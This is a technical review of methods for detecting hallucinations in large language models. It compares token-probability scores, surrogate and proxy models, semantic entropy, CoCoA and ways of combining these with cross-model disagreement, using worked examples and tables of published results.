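In 14 languages, the overlap between the words the method flagged and the words people had marked was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Flagging every word would have scored about the same, and other methods reached about 0.6. The method's scores correlated somewhat with the human labels, from 0.11 for Mandarin to 0.42 for Italian.

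A verifier can also process many sampled answers instead of one. In *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026), open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters process 10 to 20 responses from GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-chat. The detector ranked first for most combinations of dataset and model, but it requires repeated sampling, which CMP avoids.

### Borrowing confidence from a surrogate

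GPT-4 and Claude did not provide token probabilities, so *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) used those of a surrogate model, Llama 2 70B. The surrogate answered the same multiple-choice question without being given the closed model's answer, and its confidence in its own answer became the score for the closed model's answer. If GPT-4 chose C and Llama gave B a high probability, the method therefore assigned high confidence to C and missed the disagreement that CMP is meant to detect.

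The surrogate still helped because the same questions tended to be hard for both models. Llama 2 70B was a better surrogate for GPT-4 than the 13-billion-parameter version, and its right and wrong answers also correlated more strongly with GPT-4's (0.39 versus 0.19). This kind of surrogate works better when it is similar to the reference model, unlike a verifier, which needs to make different mistakes from the model it checks.

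Shrivastava and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its confidence and mixed the two numbers:

$$C = (1-\alpha)\,C_{\text{stated}} + \alpha\,C_{\text{surrogate}}$$

Across 12 datasets, GPT-4's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.646, the surrogate's confidence 0.657 and the mixture of the two 0.699. The best weight on the surrogate, $\alpha$, was 0.4 for GPT-4, but an $\alpha$ of 0.001 already gave 0.692. Most of the gain therefore came from using the surrogate to break ties, which were common because GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 for half of the questions. Sampling GPT-4's stated confidence several times raised its AUROC to 0.719, and adding the surrogate raised it to 0.741, so the surrogate supplied some information that repeated sampling did not.

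### Using a larger model to label tokens

A second model can also help show whether uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A small model may have high entropy after both, but a larger model should have high entropy only after the second.

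"Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models" compares a small and a large LLaMA model on the same Wikipedia text, at tokens where the small model's entropy is between 2 and 3 bits. It labels the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the large model's entropy is close to 0, and roughly aleatoric if the large model's entropy is also between 2 and 3 bits. It then trains a linear probe to predict these labels from the small model's internal state, so the large model isn't needed once the probe is trained.

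The probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on Wikipedia and 0.82 on code with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. The small model's own entropy scored 0.54 on Wikipedia, but the test covered only a narrow band of entropy, which made a low score likely. The test also left out intermediate cases, and including them lowered accuracy for a similar pair of models from above 85% to about 75%.

These figures measure how well the probe predicts the larger model's entropy, not whether an answer is wrong. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model has gaps in its knowledge, which the method counts as aleatoric uncertainty. A larger model that is confidently wrong would make a token look knowable. When Tomov and colleagues tested similar probes on ambiguous questions, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

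### Training a proxy to imitate a closed model

Some researchers train the second model as a proxy that imitates the first, to recover the uncertainty that a closed model's API doesn't expose rather than to get a second opinion. The better the proxy imitates the closed model, the more closely it should reproduce that model's confident errors. A perfect proxy for the Mistral model in the publisher example would also give "J.K. Rowling" a probability of 0.99.

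The proxy that Cui and colleagues built shows how much imitation contributes. They collected ten answers to each of 100 prompts from the closed model and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to produce similar ones. Training continued until a second network could no longer reliably tell the two models' answers apart. They then ran the closed model's answers through the proxy and used its logits to compute a Dirichlet-based score like LogTokU. For the two open models in the test, they could also compute LogTokU from each model's own logits.

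| AUROC on TruthfulQA | Model's own logits | Untrained 3B reader | Trained 3B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.722 | 0.780 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.660 | 0.723 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4 | Hidden | 0.778 | 0.808 |

For both open models, about 70% of the improvement came from having a different model read the answer, before any imitation training. This suggests that the proxy helps largely by providing a second opinion. The result is also evidence that a much weaker verifier can detect a stronger model's errors, a case Gorbett and Jana did not test. The choice of score also matters, since the trained proxy's plain token entropy reached only 0.737 on GPT-4's answers.

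On TriviaQA, however, Qwen3-32B's own logits scored higher than the trained proxy (0.752 versus 0.694). Half of the proxy's training prompts came from the dataset used for testing, which may have helped it. For LLaMA2-70B on TruthfulQA, an 8-billion-parameter proxy scored lower than the 3-billion-parameter one (0.780 versus 0.802). Cui and colleagues suggest that larger models are more overconfident.

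## What happens when token scores are combined with one model's self-consistency?

Combining token scores with self-consistency usually detects errors better than using either alone. Researchers have tested this combination more than any other. It needs no second model, because the token probabilities can be saved from the same answers sampled to measure self-consistency. But the gains are often small, and neither score reveals the error when a model repeats a wrong answer with high probability.

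### Weighting each meaning by its probability

Semantic entropy was an early combination of this kind. The original version, in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), weights each meaning by the summed probabilities of the sampled texts that express it. Another version weights each meaning by the number of those texts. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses "cluster-assignment entropy" for the version with counts, while *SENECA* (2026) uses "discrete" for that version and "white-box" for the one with probabilities.

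The result depends on the details of the weighting. Suppose a model answers the publisher question five times. It writes "Scholastic" (probability 0.40) twice, and "It was Scholastic" (0.05), "Bloomsbury" (0.20) and "J.K. Rowling" (0.10) once each.

| How the entropy is estimated | Result (nats) | Result if all samples share one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Count the samples | 0.95 | 0 |
| Rescale the five probabilities to add up to 1 | 0.74 | 0 |
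| The same, with each distinct text included once | 0.93 | 0 |
| Rescaled weights, but logarithms of the raw sums | 1.22 | Above 0 |
| Average of $-\log$ of the raw sums over the meanings found | 1.57 | Above 0 |

The second row follows the formula in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026). This formula gives probable texts too much weight, because sampling already draws them more often. Counting each distinct text once removes this bias, but the sum still omits texts the model could have written but did not. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) therefore treats the sum for each meaning as a lower bound. In the example, the probability of "Scholastic" in any wording is at least 0.45. The method's good results depended heavily on adding these bounds to a Bayesian estimate of the entropy. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) warns that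 weighting a fixed set of samples is accurate only if the set includes texts with very high probability.

The last column matters most for confident errors. If every sample means "J.K. Rowling", that meaning gets all the rescaled weight, and the entropy is 0 whether the raw probabilities add up to 0.95 or 0.30. Rescaling therefore discards the token-level information when all the samples agree, which is when self-consistency can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With raw logarithms, the two cases would score 0.05 and 1.20. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* reports that the estimate in the fourth row, which keeps the raw logarithms, gave better results for every method that estimates semantic entropy.

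Farquhar and colleagues found that the versions with counts and probabilities performed about equally well, but *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) tested both on four commercial models and found a difference. On two mathematical datasets, a reading-comprehension dataset and HotpotQA, the probability-weighted version had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54, while the version with counts had 0.57 to 0.80.

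Their calibration figures point to overconfidence. GPT-4o answered 40% of one mathematical dataset correctly, and the weighted score had a calibration error of 0.60, the same as if it had given every answer a confidence of about 1. Long answers can produce this effect. If two solutions have log-probabilities of −20 and −30, rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 gives the first more than 99.99% of the weight, and the entropy is almost 0 even if the solutions disagree. This is less likely to explain the results on HotpotQA, where answers are short and the conversion to a scale from 0 to 1 may be the cause. Bouchard and Chauhan had earlier chosen the version with counts because the weighted one has no upper bound and is hard to normalise.

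### Multiplying the two kinds of uncertainty

CoCoA, a method that Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, introduced, keeps the two signals separate and multiplies them. It scores one particular answer $y$, usually the greedy one, against $M$ sampled alternatives $y_1, \ldots, y_M$:

$$U(y) = u(y) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y, y_i)\bigr)$$

The first factor, $u(y)$, is a token-level score such as the negative sequence log-probability, perplexity or mean token entropy. The second is the average dissimilarity between the answer and the alternatives. The score $s$ ranges from 0 to 1 and comes from a model trained to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings.

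The derivation uses minimum Bayes risk, a rule from machine translation for choosing the output with the lowest expected loss. If $r(y, y')$ is the loss from giving answer $y$ when $y'$ is right, the risk is

$$R(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\bigl[r(y, y')\bigr]$$

where $y'$ follows the model's own distribution of answers. A loss of 1 for any text other than $y'$ gives a risk of $1 - p(y)$, a token-level score. A loss of $1 - s(y, y')$ gives the average dissimilarity. Vashurin and colleagues choose the loss $u(y)\,(1 - s(y, y'))$. Since $u(y)$ does not depend on $y'$, it moves outside the average, which leaves the product.

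This places both signals in one framework, but it does not show that multiplication is the right way to combine them. The product comes from the choice of loss, and a loss of $u(y) + 1 - s(y, y')$ would give a sum instead, so the case for the product is empirical. The framework also treats the model's own distribution as the truth, so a wrong answer that the model strongly favours has a low risk by definition.

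A small example shows how the product behaves, with the negative log-probability as $u$:

| Answer | Token uncertainty | Average dissimilarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful tokens, varied meanings | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Doubtful tokens, one meaning | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain tokens, varied meanings | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Certain tokens, one meaning | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product is zero whenever either factor is zero, so CoCoA flags an answer only if both signals indicate doubt. This helps in the second row if the model knows the answer and is only unsure how to phrase it. But if the model repeats a wrong answer in several wordings, the product is zero even though the token probabilities indicated doubt. Real similarity scores are rarely exactly 1, which reduces the problem. With a dissimilarity of 0.02, the product is 0.03 for a token uncertainty of 1.50 and 0.0002 for one of 0.01,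 so token uncertainty still affects the ranking.

The third row cannot occur when $u$ comes from the probability of the whole answer. An answer with probability $p$ makes up a share $p$ of the samples on average, so the expected dissimilarity is at most $1 - p$. The third row can nearly occur when $u$ is an average per token. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, $u$ is only about 0.01, but the model would write that exact text just 37% of the time. The other samples could differ widely in meaning, and the product would still be tiny.

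### How much CoCoA improves on its parts

Vashurin and colleagues tested base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B on four question-answering datasets, two translation datasets and one summarisation dataset. They measured the prediction rejection ratio, which is how much average quality rises when a system rejects its most uncertain answers first, up to half of them. The ratio is scaled so that random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. The table averages their results over the three models.

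| Prediction rejection ratio | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SAR | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Average dissimilarity alone | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Sequence probability alone | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Perplexity alone | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| CoCoA with perplexity | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

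CoCoA with sequence probability beat both of its factors for every model and kind of task. The gain over the better factor was about 0.1 in translation, but only 0.01 to 0.03 in question answering. The paper has no error bars. The three models answered the same questions from seven datasets, so the 21 runs are not independent, although Vashurin and colleagues argue that they are.

Adding the factors worked less well than multiplying them. That was not a strong test of addition, because the factors have different scales. A negative log-probability can be 20 or more for a long answer, while dissimilarity never exceeds 1, so the token term dominates an unweighted sum. A product avoids this problem because doubling every value of one factor leaves the ranking unchanged. A sum with a tuned weight might have done better.

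They also found that comparing the chosen answer with each sample worked better as a measure of self-consistency than averaging the dissimilarity over all pairs of samples, which is the method Hamidieh and colleagues use. The all-pairs average gives one value for the whole question, so an answer that matches most of the samples gets the same value as one that matches none.

Sampling is the most computationally demanding step, and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that CoCoA may be too slow where speed is critical. Vashurin and colleagues offer a faster version, CoCoA Light, in which a small network predicts the dissimilarity from the model's internal state. Training the network requires samples but no labelled answers. With sequence probability, CoCoA Light averaged 0.48 on question answering, 0.50 on translation and 0.30 on summarization,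 close to the full method. It can't be used with closed models, because users can't see their internal states.

### When all the samples have one meaning

In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY examined how often self-consistency fails completely and whether token scores help when it does. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini) on seven datasets of 30 to 200 examples each. The datasets included questions on finance and law, summaries of invented financial texts, and photographs of handwritten cheques. For most datasets, they drew ten responses per question and requested five candidate tokens at each position.

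They tested CoCoA and three methods of their own. TopK, which needs no labelled answers for training, uses the token probabilities of all $N$ responses:

$$U_{\text{TopK}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \operatorname{Var}_i(\bar{\ell}_i)$$

Here $H_i$ is the mean token entropy of response $i$, and $\bar{\ell}_i$ is the response's average log-probability per token. The entropy is computed from the returned candidate tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The variance term is large when the model's confidence varies widely between responses.

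The other two methods need labelled examples. Gated returns an entropy over meanings when the responses form at least two groups. When they form only one, it uses a logistic regression trained on token features such as the smallest margin and the largest jump in entropy. Stacked trains one logistic regression on both semantic and token features and applies it to every question.

A weakness of Gated is that one branch returns an entropy and the other a probability, without putting them on a common scale. With plain semantic entropy, a nine-to-one split among ten responses scores 0.33 nats, so it would rank as safer than a unanimous answer that the classifier gives a 40% chance of being hallucinated.

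Semantic entropy is zero when all of a model's responses to a question fall into one group. This happened for 39% (AmbigQA) to 99% (financial summaries) of the questions that a model answered with a hallucination. Among questions with zero semantic entropy, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinated questions than for the others on six of the seven datasets, so token probabilities often still contained information about hallucination.

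TopK's usefulness varied by dataset. Between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated questions in the blind spot had a TopK score below the median for non-hallucinated ones. An uninformative score would put 50% there, so TopK was fairly useful on the dataset with 21% and useless on the one with 56%. These figures also give a minimum for the errors that both signals miss. On the financial summaries, at least a fifth of the hallucinated questions (21% of 99%) had a single meaning and a TopK score below the non-hallucinated median. A check based on another model's answers would have to catch errors like these to add much.

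Some of the blind spot comes from the way Pawar and colleagues grouped the responses. They put a response into an existing group if its embedding was similar enough, with a threshold between 0.80 and 0.95. Two summaries that differ in one figure, or two cheque amounts that differ in one digit, can easily end up in the same group. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 on the financial summaries and 0.50 on the cheques. A score that used the same similarities without forming groups reached 0.75 and 0.77. So the responses did vary in some of these cases, but the grouping hid the variation.

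### No method wins everywhere

Stacked led or shared the lead in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, Gated in three and the purely semantic scores in one. GPT-5.1's results show how much the order changes between datasets:

| AUROC, GPT-5.1 | Finance and law | AmbigQA | HotpotQA | SQuAD | Financial summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
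| TopK | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| CoCoA, sequence probability | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Gated | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Stacked | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Token scores did best on finance and law, where a typical hallucination changed only the year in a date. CoCoA did best on AmbigQA for all four models. On SQuAD, where the right answer is a short extract from a text, response length was the strongest feature. Pawar and colleagues caution that Stacked's success there may reflect the task's format more than any general sign of hallucination.

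Stacked's lead is also less secure than the count suggests. The count uses the best of Stacked's three variants, while TopK has only one. With GPT-4.1-mini, the leading method's 95% confidence interval overlapped a competitor's on every dataset. The results also changed substantially in a second run with newly generated answers from the same model. On finance and law, Stacked fell from 0.75 to 0.63 and TopK from 0.74 to 0.62. On the financial summaries, TopK fell from 0.61 to 0.31, far below chance. Still, Stacked's best variant was within 0.05 of the leader in 20 of the 26 combinations, so Stacked is a reasonable first choice for someone with labelled data.

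Access to token probabilities also limited the results. Pawar and colleagues obtained log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but users have reported that OpenAI's reasoning models don't return them, so access may depend on the settings. GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token. When a single candidate's probability is rescaled to 1, the entropy is zero, so only TopK's variance term was left. With GPT-4.1-mini on the finance and law questions, using three candidates instead of one raised TopK's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.72 and Stacked's average from 0.63 to 0.74. The same change made almost no difference on SQuAD.

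### Training a combination on many scores

Chauhan and colleagues tested four kinds of trained combination on a larger scale: a weighted average, logistic regression, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on nine datasets of short questions, code and paragraphs of facts. For short questions, the inputs included six token-level scores from the original response, several measures of agreement among ten further samples, and the model's judgement of its own answer.

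In Chauhan and colleagues' comparison, the best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. The average gain in AUROC on short questions was a modest 0.02 to 0.05, depending on the model. They picked the best single score by its results on the test data, which nobody could do in practice, and this favours the single scores. But they also report the best of four combinations, which favours the combinations. Even without choosing among combinations, logistic regression beats the best single score in 25 settings, ties in five and loses in two, based on their tables, which are rounded to two decimals.

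Training took little data. The weighted average often stopped improving after 100 to 200 labelled answers and logistic regression after 200 to 300, while the tree-based methods needed 300 to 500. The trained combinations were also much better calibrated than most single scores. Bouchard and Chauhan had earlier tuned a weighted average on six benchmarks with older models. With Gemini 1.0 Pro, it ranked first or second on four of them, but logistic regression did worse than most of the scores it combined. The best method may therefore depend on which scores are combined.

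A combination trained on one dataset also worked on a related one. On the new dataset, it beat the best single score in 23 of 28 tests and tied in two. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of a combination trained on the new dataset. Each test kept the subject and model the same, for example by moving from one set of mathematical problems to another. It remains untested whether a combination trained on mathematics would work on trivia, or one trained on GPT-4o would work on Gemini.

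Chauhan and colleagues conclude that trained combinations consistently outperform fixed ones such as CoCoA. However, their version of CoCoA multiplies confidences, while the original multiplies uncertainties, and this can reverse the ranking. Suppose answer A has a token confidence of 0.5 and perfect agreement among the samples, while answer B has 0.8 for both. Multiplying confidences ranks B higher, with 0.64 against 0.5, but multiplying uncertainties ranks A higher because its samples have no disagreement, which makes its combined uncertainty zero.

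| | Answer A | Answer B | More doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of uncertainties (original) | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | B |
| Product of confidences | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | A |

The original rule flags an answer when both signals are bad, and the altered rule flags it when either is. The altered rule did fairly well, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was the best single score on HotpotQA and on one of the mathematical datasets. But these results are little evidence of how well the original rule works.

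### Why the two studies value token scores differently

Pawar and colleagues present token probabilities as a valuable complement to self-consistency, while Chauhan and colleagues conclude that combinations of token scores alone offer limited benefit. Part of the conflict disappears because the second conclusion is about the gain from combining token scores, not about how good the best one is. A combination of the six token scores beat the best of the six in only 11 of 20 settings, while a combination of text-only scores beat the best text-only score in 19 of 20. The six token scores all summarise the same probabilities, so combining them adds little new information.

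Averages over their five datasets of short questions make this clearer:

| Average AUROC | Best token score | Token scores combined | Best text-only score | Text-only scores combined | Everything combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

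For the two GPT models, token probabilities from a single response did about as well as agreement among ten further samples, using far less compute. They did much worse for the Gemini models. On SimpleQA, no token score for Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded 0.54. The model was right 54% of the time, and most of its token scores had a calibration error of 0.46, which suggests that it gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1. This is possibly because the model reasons before it answers, and the answer's tokens may then be near-certain whether or not the reasoning was sound. Pawar and colleagues tested no Gemini models, so they would not have seen this failure.

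The studies also compared token scores with agreement measures of different strength. Pawar and colleagues used a semantic entropy that often performed close to chance, partly because of how they grouped responses. Chauhan and colleagues used several stronger measures, including some based on natural language inference, so token scores had less to add. Pawar and colleagues also drew token features from all ten responses instead of one, but this seems to matter less. In Chauhan and colleagues' tables, averaging the length-normalised probability over all the samples raised its AUROC by about 0.01 for the GPT models and 0.03 to 0.04 for the Gemini models.

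The gain of 0.02 to 0.05 between the last two columns of the table may come partly from P(True), because the full combination adds both P(True) and token probabilities to agreement among samples. P(True) is the probability that a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is correct, so it comes from a second query rather than from the original answer's tokens. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on one mathematical dataset, P(True) alone scored 0.86, compared with 0.79 for all the text-only scores combined. The columns also may not cover exactly the same questions. On HotpotQA, Flash's best text-only score (0.828) is higher than its best score overall (0.818), although the overall set includes the text-only scores.

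Neither study trained the same combination with and without the answer's token scores while holding everything else fixed, so it is still uncertain how much those scores add to good measures of self-consistency.

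## By what rule could a token-level score be joined to cross-model disagreement?

The simplest rule, replacing one term in Hamidieh and colleagues' sum with a token-level score, fails because the substitution breaks a cancellation that the sum depends on. Other rules avoid this problem but have different weaknesses. Very few experiments have tested them, so the derivations and worked examples in this section are this report's own unless the text credits a study.

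### What the existing sum measures

Self-similarity cancels when the self-consistency score, $1 - S_{\text{self}}$, is added to the epistemic score, $S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{cross}}$. Total uncertainty is therefore just the average dissimilarity between the reference model's answers and the other models' answers. Suppose cross-similarity is 0.40 on two questions:

| | Question A | Question B |
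|---|---|---|
| Self-similarity | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Self-consistency score | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Epistemic score | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Questions A and B have the same total uncertainty. On A, the model keeps giving one answer that the other models mostly don't share, while on B its own answers vary.

Self-consistency still affects the total indirectly, because answers that differ from one another cannot all match another model's answer. With cosine similarity, $S_{\text{cross}}$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{S_{\text{self}}}$. The total is therefore at least 0.33 when self-similarity is 0.45, but can be as low as 0.03 when self-similarity is 0.95.

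In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) explain why average dissimilarity should detect errors. If the other model always gave the true answer, cross-similarity would be the probability that the reference model's answer is correct. They expect a weaker version of this relationship to hold for imperfect models.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tried unequal weights, with $\lambda$ on the self-consistency score and $1-\lambda$ on the epistemic score. Their weighted sum can be rearranged as

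$$(2\lambda - 1)(1 - S_{\text{self}}) + (1-\lambda)(1 - S_{\text{cross}})$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the model's own variation has no effect. It adds to the uncertainty above 0.5 and reduces it below 0.5. Averaged over nine tasks (excluding translation, where the paper's tables conflict), the AUROC was 0.696 at $\lambda = 0.4$, 0.710 at 0.5 and 0.702 at 0.6. A weight of 0.6 was about 0.01 better on TriviaQA, NQ-open and AmbigQA. The differences are small, but they suggest that self-consistency adds little once cross-similarity is available.

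The cancellation also hides the bias from comparing each sample with itself. If different answers to question B have an average similarity of 0.45, two samples give a self-similarity of about 0.73 when these self-comparisons are included, and the epistemic score is 0.33 instead of 0.05. The total is unaffected, but a rule that uses the epistemic score without the self-consistency score keeps the full error. Averaging only over pairs of different samples removes the bias.

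### Why a token score cannot replace the self-consistency term

Let $t$ be a token-level score for the reference model's answer. If it replaces the self-consistency score, the sum becomes

$$t + S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{cross}}$$

Self-similarity is no longer cancelled out, so the uncertainty rises as the model's answers agree more with one another. If $t$ is 0.30 on both questions, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.35, although the answers to both are equally far from the other models' answers. A high score for A is defensible, since the model could be confidently wrong, but no evidence justifies so low a score for B.

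The terms also have different units. Log-probabilities come in nats or bits, and similarities have no unit. Suppose the average negative log-probability is 0.05 nats for A and 0.50 nats for B:

| Unit of the token score | Question A | Question B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nats | 0.05 + 0.55 = 0.60 | 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 | A |
| Bits | 0.07 + 0.55 = 0.62 | 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77 | B |

Changing the unit reverses the ranking.

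It is better to combine the token score with the whole dissimilarity, $d = 1 - S_{\text{cross}}$, which does not penalise self-agreement. However, $t + d$ can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose the reference model answers the publisher question with "Scholastic" and "Bloomsbury" equally often, while the other models always answer "Scholastic". The token score is 0.69 nats and $d$ is 0.50, and both numbers come from the same 50/50 split. If the reference model instead always answers "J.K. Rowling" and three of four other models contradict it, $t$ is almost 0 and $d$ is 0.75. The sum is therefore 1.19 for the uncertain model and 0.75 for the confident error. Uncertainty within the reference model may deserve extra weight, but evidence about errors should determine how much, rather than the choice of unit.

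### How different rules treat the same answers

The table applies three rules to four invented answers. For the standardised sum, both scores average 0.40 over a larger set of questions, with standard deviations of 0.40 for $t$ and 0.30 for $d$. The gate accepts answers with $t$ below 0.2, flags those above 0.8 and queries the other models about the rest.

| Answer | $t$ | $d$ | Standardised sum | Product | Gate |
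|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error that others contradict | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.04 | Accepts |
| Hesitant error that others contradict | 0.90 | 0.75 | 2.42 | 0.68 | Flags |
| Right answer in unusual wording | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.06 | Asks, then accepts |
| Right answer in ordinary wording | 0.05 | 0.10 | −1.88 | 0.01 | Accepts |

No rule that uses only $t$ and $d$ can distinguish every error from every right answer. A confident error that every model shares can have the same scores as the right answer in the last row, and a right answer that weaker models contradict can have the same scores as the confident error in the first row.

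### Adding standardised scores

Standardising a score means subtracting its average over a set of questions and dividing by its standard deviation. The result has no unit, so the choice between nats and bits no longer matters. However, the averages depend on the set of questions, and averages from trivia may not suit mathematics. A few enormous perplexities can also inflate the standard deviation until ordinary differences disappear. Using logarithms or ranks reduces this effect.

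A sum also lets confidence offset disagreement. In the table, disagreement adds 1.17 to the score of the confident error, and the low token score subtracts 0.88. The error still scores higher than both right answers, but only slightly higher than an average question.

Equal weights can even make detection worse. Suppose each score follows a bell curve, with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and the two scores have a correlation $\rho$ within each group. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points at which the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ equals the two AUROCs. The AUROC of an equally weighted sum is then

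$$\Phi\left(\frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}\right)$$

The next table applies this model to the AUROCs that Hamidieh and colleagues measured for Mistral-7B. Only the first two rows are measurements. The first column treats an average over eight tasks as if it were one task.

| AUROC | Eight-task average | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy alone (measured) | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Total uncertainty alone (measured) | 0.72 | 0.82 |
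| Equal weights, no correlation | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Equal weights, correlation of 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Best weights, no correlation | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Best weights, correlation of 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

On the eight-task average, token entropy is so weak that adding it to the disagreement score with equal weight would lower the AUROC even if the two were uncorrelated. On TriviaQA, the sum would help only if the correlation were low. With the best weights, the gain is at most about 0.03. These estimates are rough because they assume normally distributed scores, which real scores are not, but they show why a weak token score should not get equal weight by default.

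Ding tested a related rule, averaging the ranks of several confidence signals from GPT-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions. The averaged rank had a correlation of 0.30 with correctness, compared with 0.31 for self-consistency alone. The error rate averaged over all levels of coverage fell from 0.44 to 0.37, but the confidence intervals were wide.

Standardising is unnecessary when both terms use the same scale. Xue and colleagues took a weighted average of $1 - S_{\text{self}}$ and $1 - S_{\text{cross}}$, both computed with a language-inference model. They also trained a graph neural network on all the pairwise comparisons to estimate a ceiling on the performance possible from this information. With a suitable weight, the average came close to that ceiling. Adding a second model raised the ceiling, sometimes even when that model was weaker than the reference model. The ceiling covers only comparisons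 between texts, so it doesn't limit what token probabilities could add.

### Multiplying the scores

CoCoA multiplies a token score by the dissimilarity among one model's samples, and its derivation extends easily to several models. If the average loss is taken over other models' answers $y'$ instead of the reference model's own, the result is

$$U(y) = u(y) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{y'}\bigl[1 - s(y, y')\bigr]$$

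which is the token score times the average dissimilarity to the other models. As in CoCoA, the choice of unit does not affect the ranking.

Multiplying the two scores gives a low result for confident errors, the errors a second model is most useful for catching. In the table, the confident error scores 0.04, below the 0.06 for a right answer in unusual wording. This is a bigger problem with disagreement between models than with disagreement among one model's samples. A model can easily be certain of an answer that every other model contradicts, but on short answers it can't be nearly certain of one text and also produce widely varying samples.

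An alternative is to flag an answer when either score is high. With $a = 1 - e^{-t}$ as a token score between 0 and 1, the rule is

$$1 - (1-a)(1-d)$$

The four answers, in table order, score 0.76, 0.90, 0.51 and 0.14, so both errors rank above both right answers. The formula treats $a$ and $d$ as independent probabilities of error, which they are not. It also gives a right answer a high score if weak auxiliary models contradict that answer, however confident the reference model is.

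### Which answers are worth a second opinion?

A gate uses one score to decide whether to compute another, which saves calls to other models. Xue and colleagues designed a gate that uses only text. It works in two stages:

1. The reference model produces ten samples at a temperature of 1, and a language-inference model measures their average dissimilarity. The gate accepts the answer if this value is below a lower threshold and flags it if the value is above an upper one.
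2. For values in between, a second model also produces ten samples. The gate flags the answer if the two models' samples differ by more than a third threshold.

They tested 20 pairs drawn from five open models, including Llama-3-70B and Mixtral, on SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They used 400 labelled questions to choose the thresholds and 400 to test them, with GPT-4 as the judge of correctness. The table shows the average results with Llama-3-70B as the second model.

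| | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain in AUROC over self-consistency | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Questions sent to the second model for 70% of that gain | 48.5% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| Questions sent for 95% of that gain | 86.5% | 78.5% | 72.0% |

The gate therefore gets most of the benefit with fewer than half of the calls, but it gets nearly all of the benefit only if the "middle" range covers most of the questions.

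Hamidieh and colleagues object that this design accepts self-consistent answers too readily. On average across their models and datasets, their epistemic score was most informative when a model's samples agreed. A gate that accepts self-consistent answers without querying another model would miss the errors among them. Pawar and colleagues found that such errors can be common.

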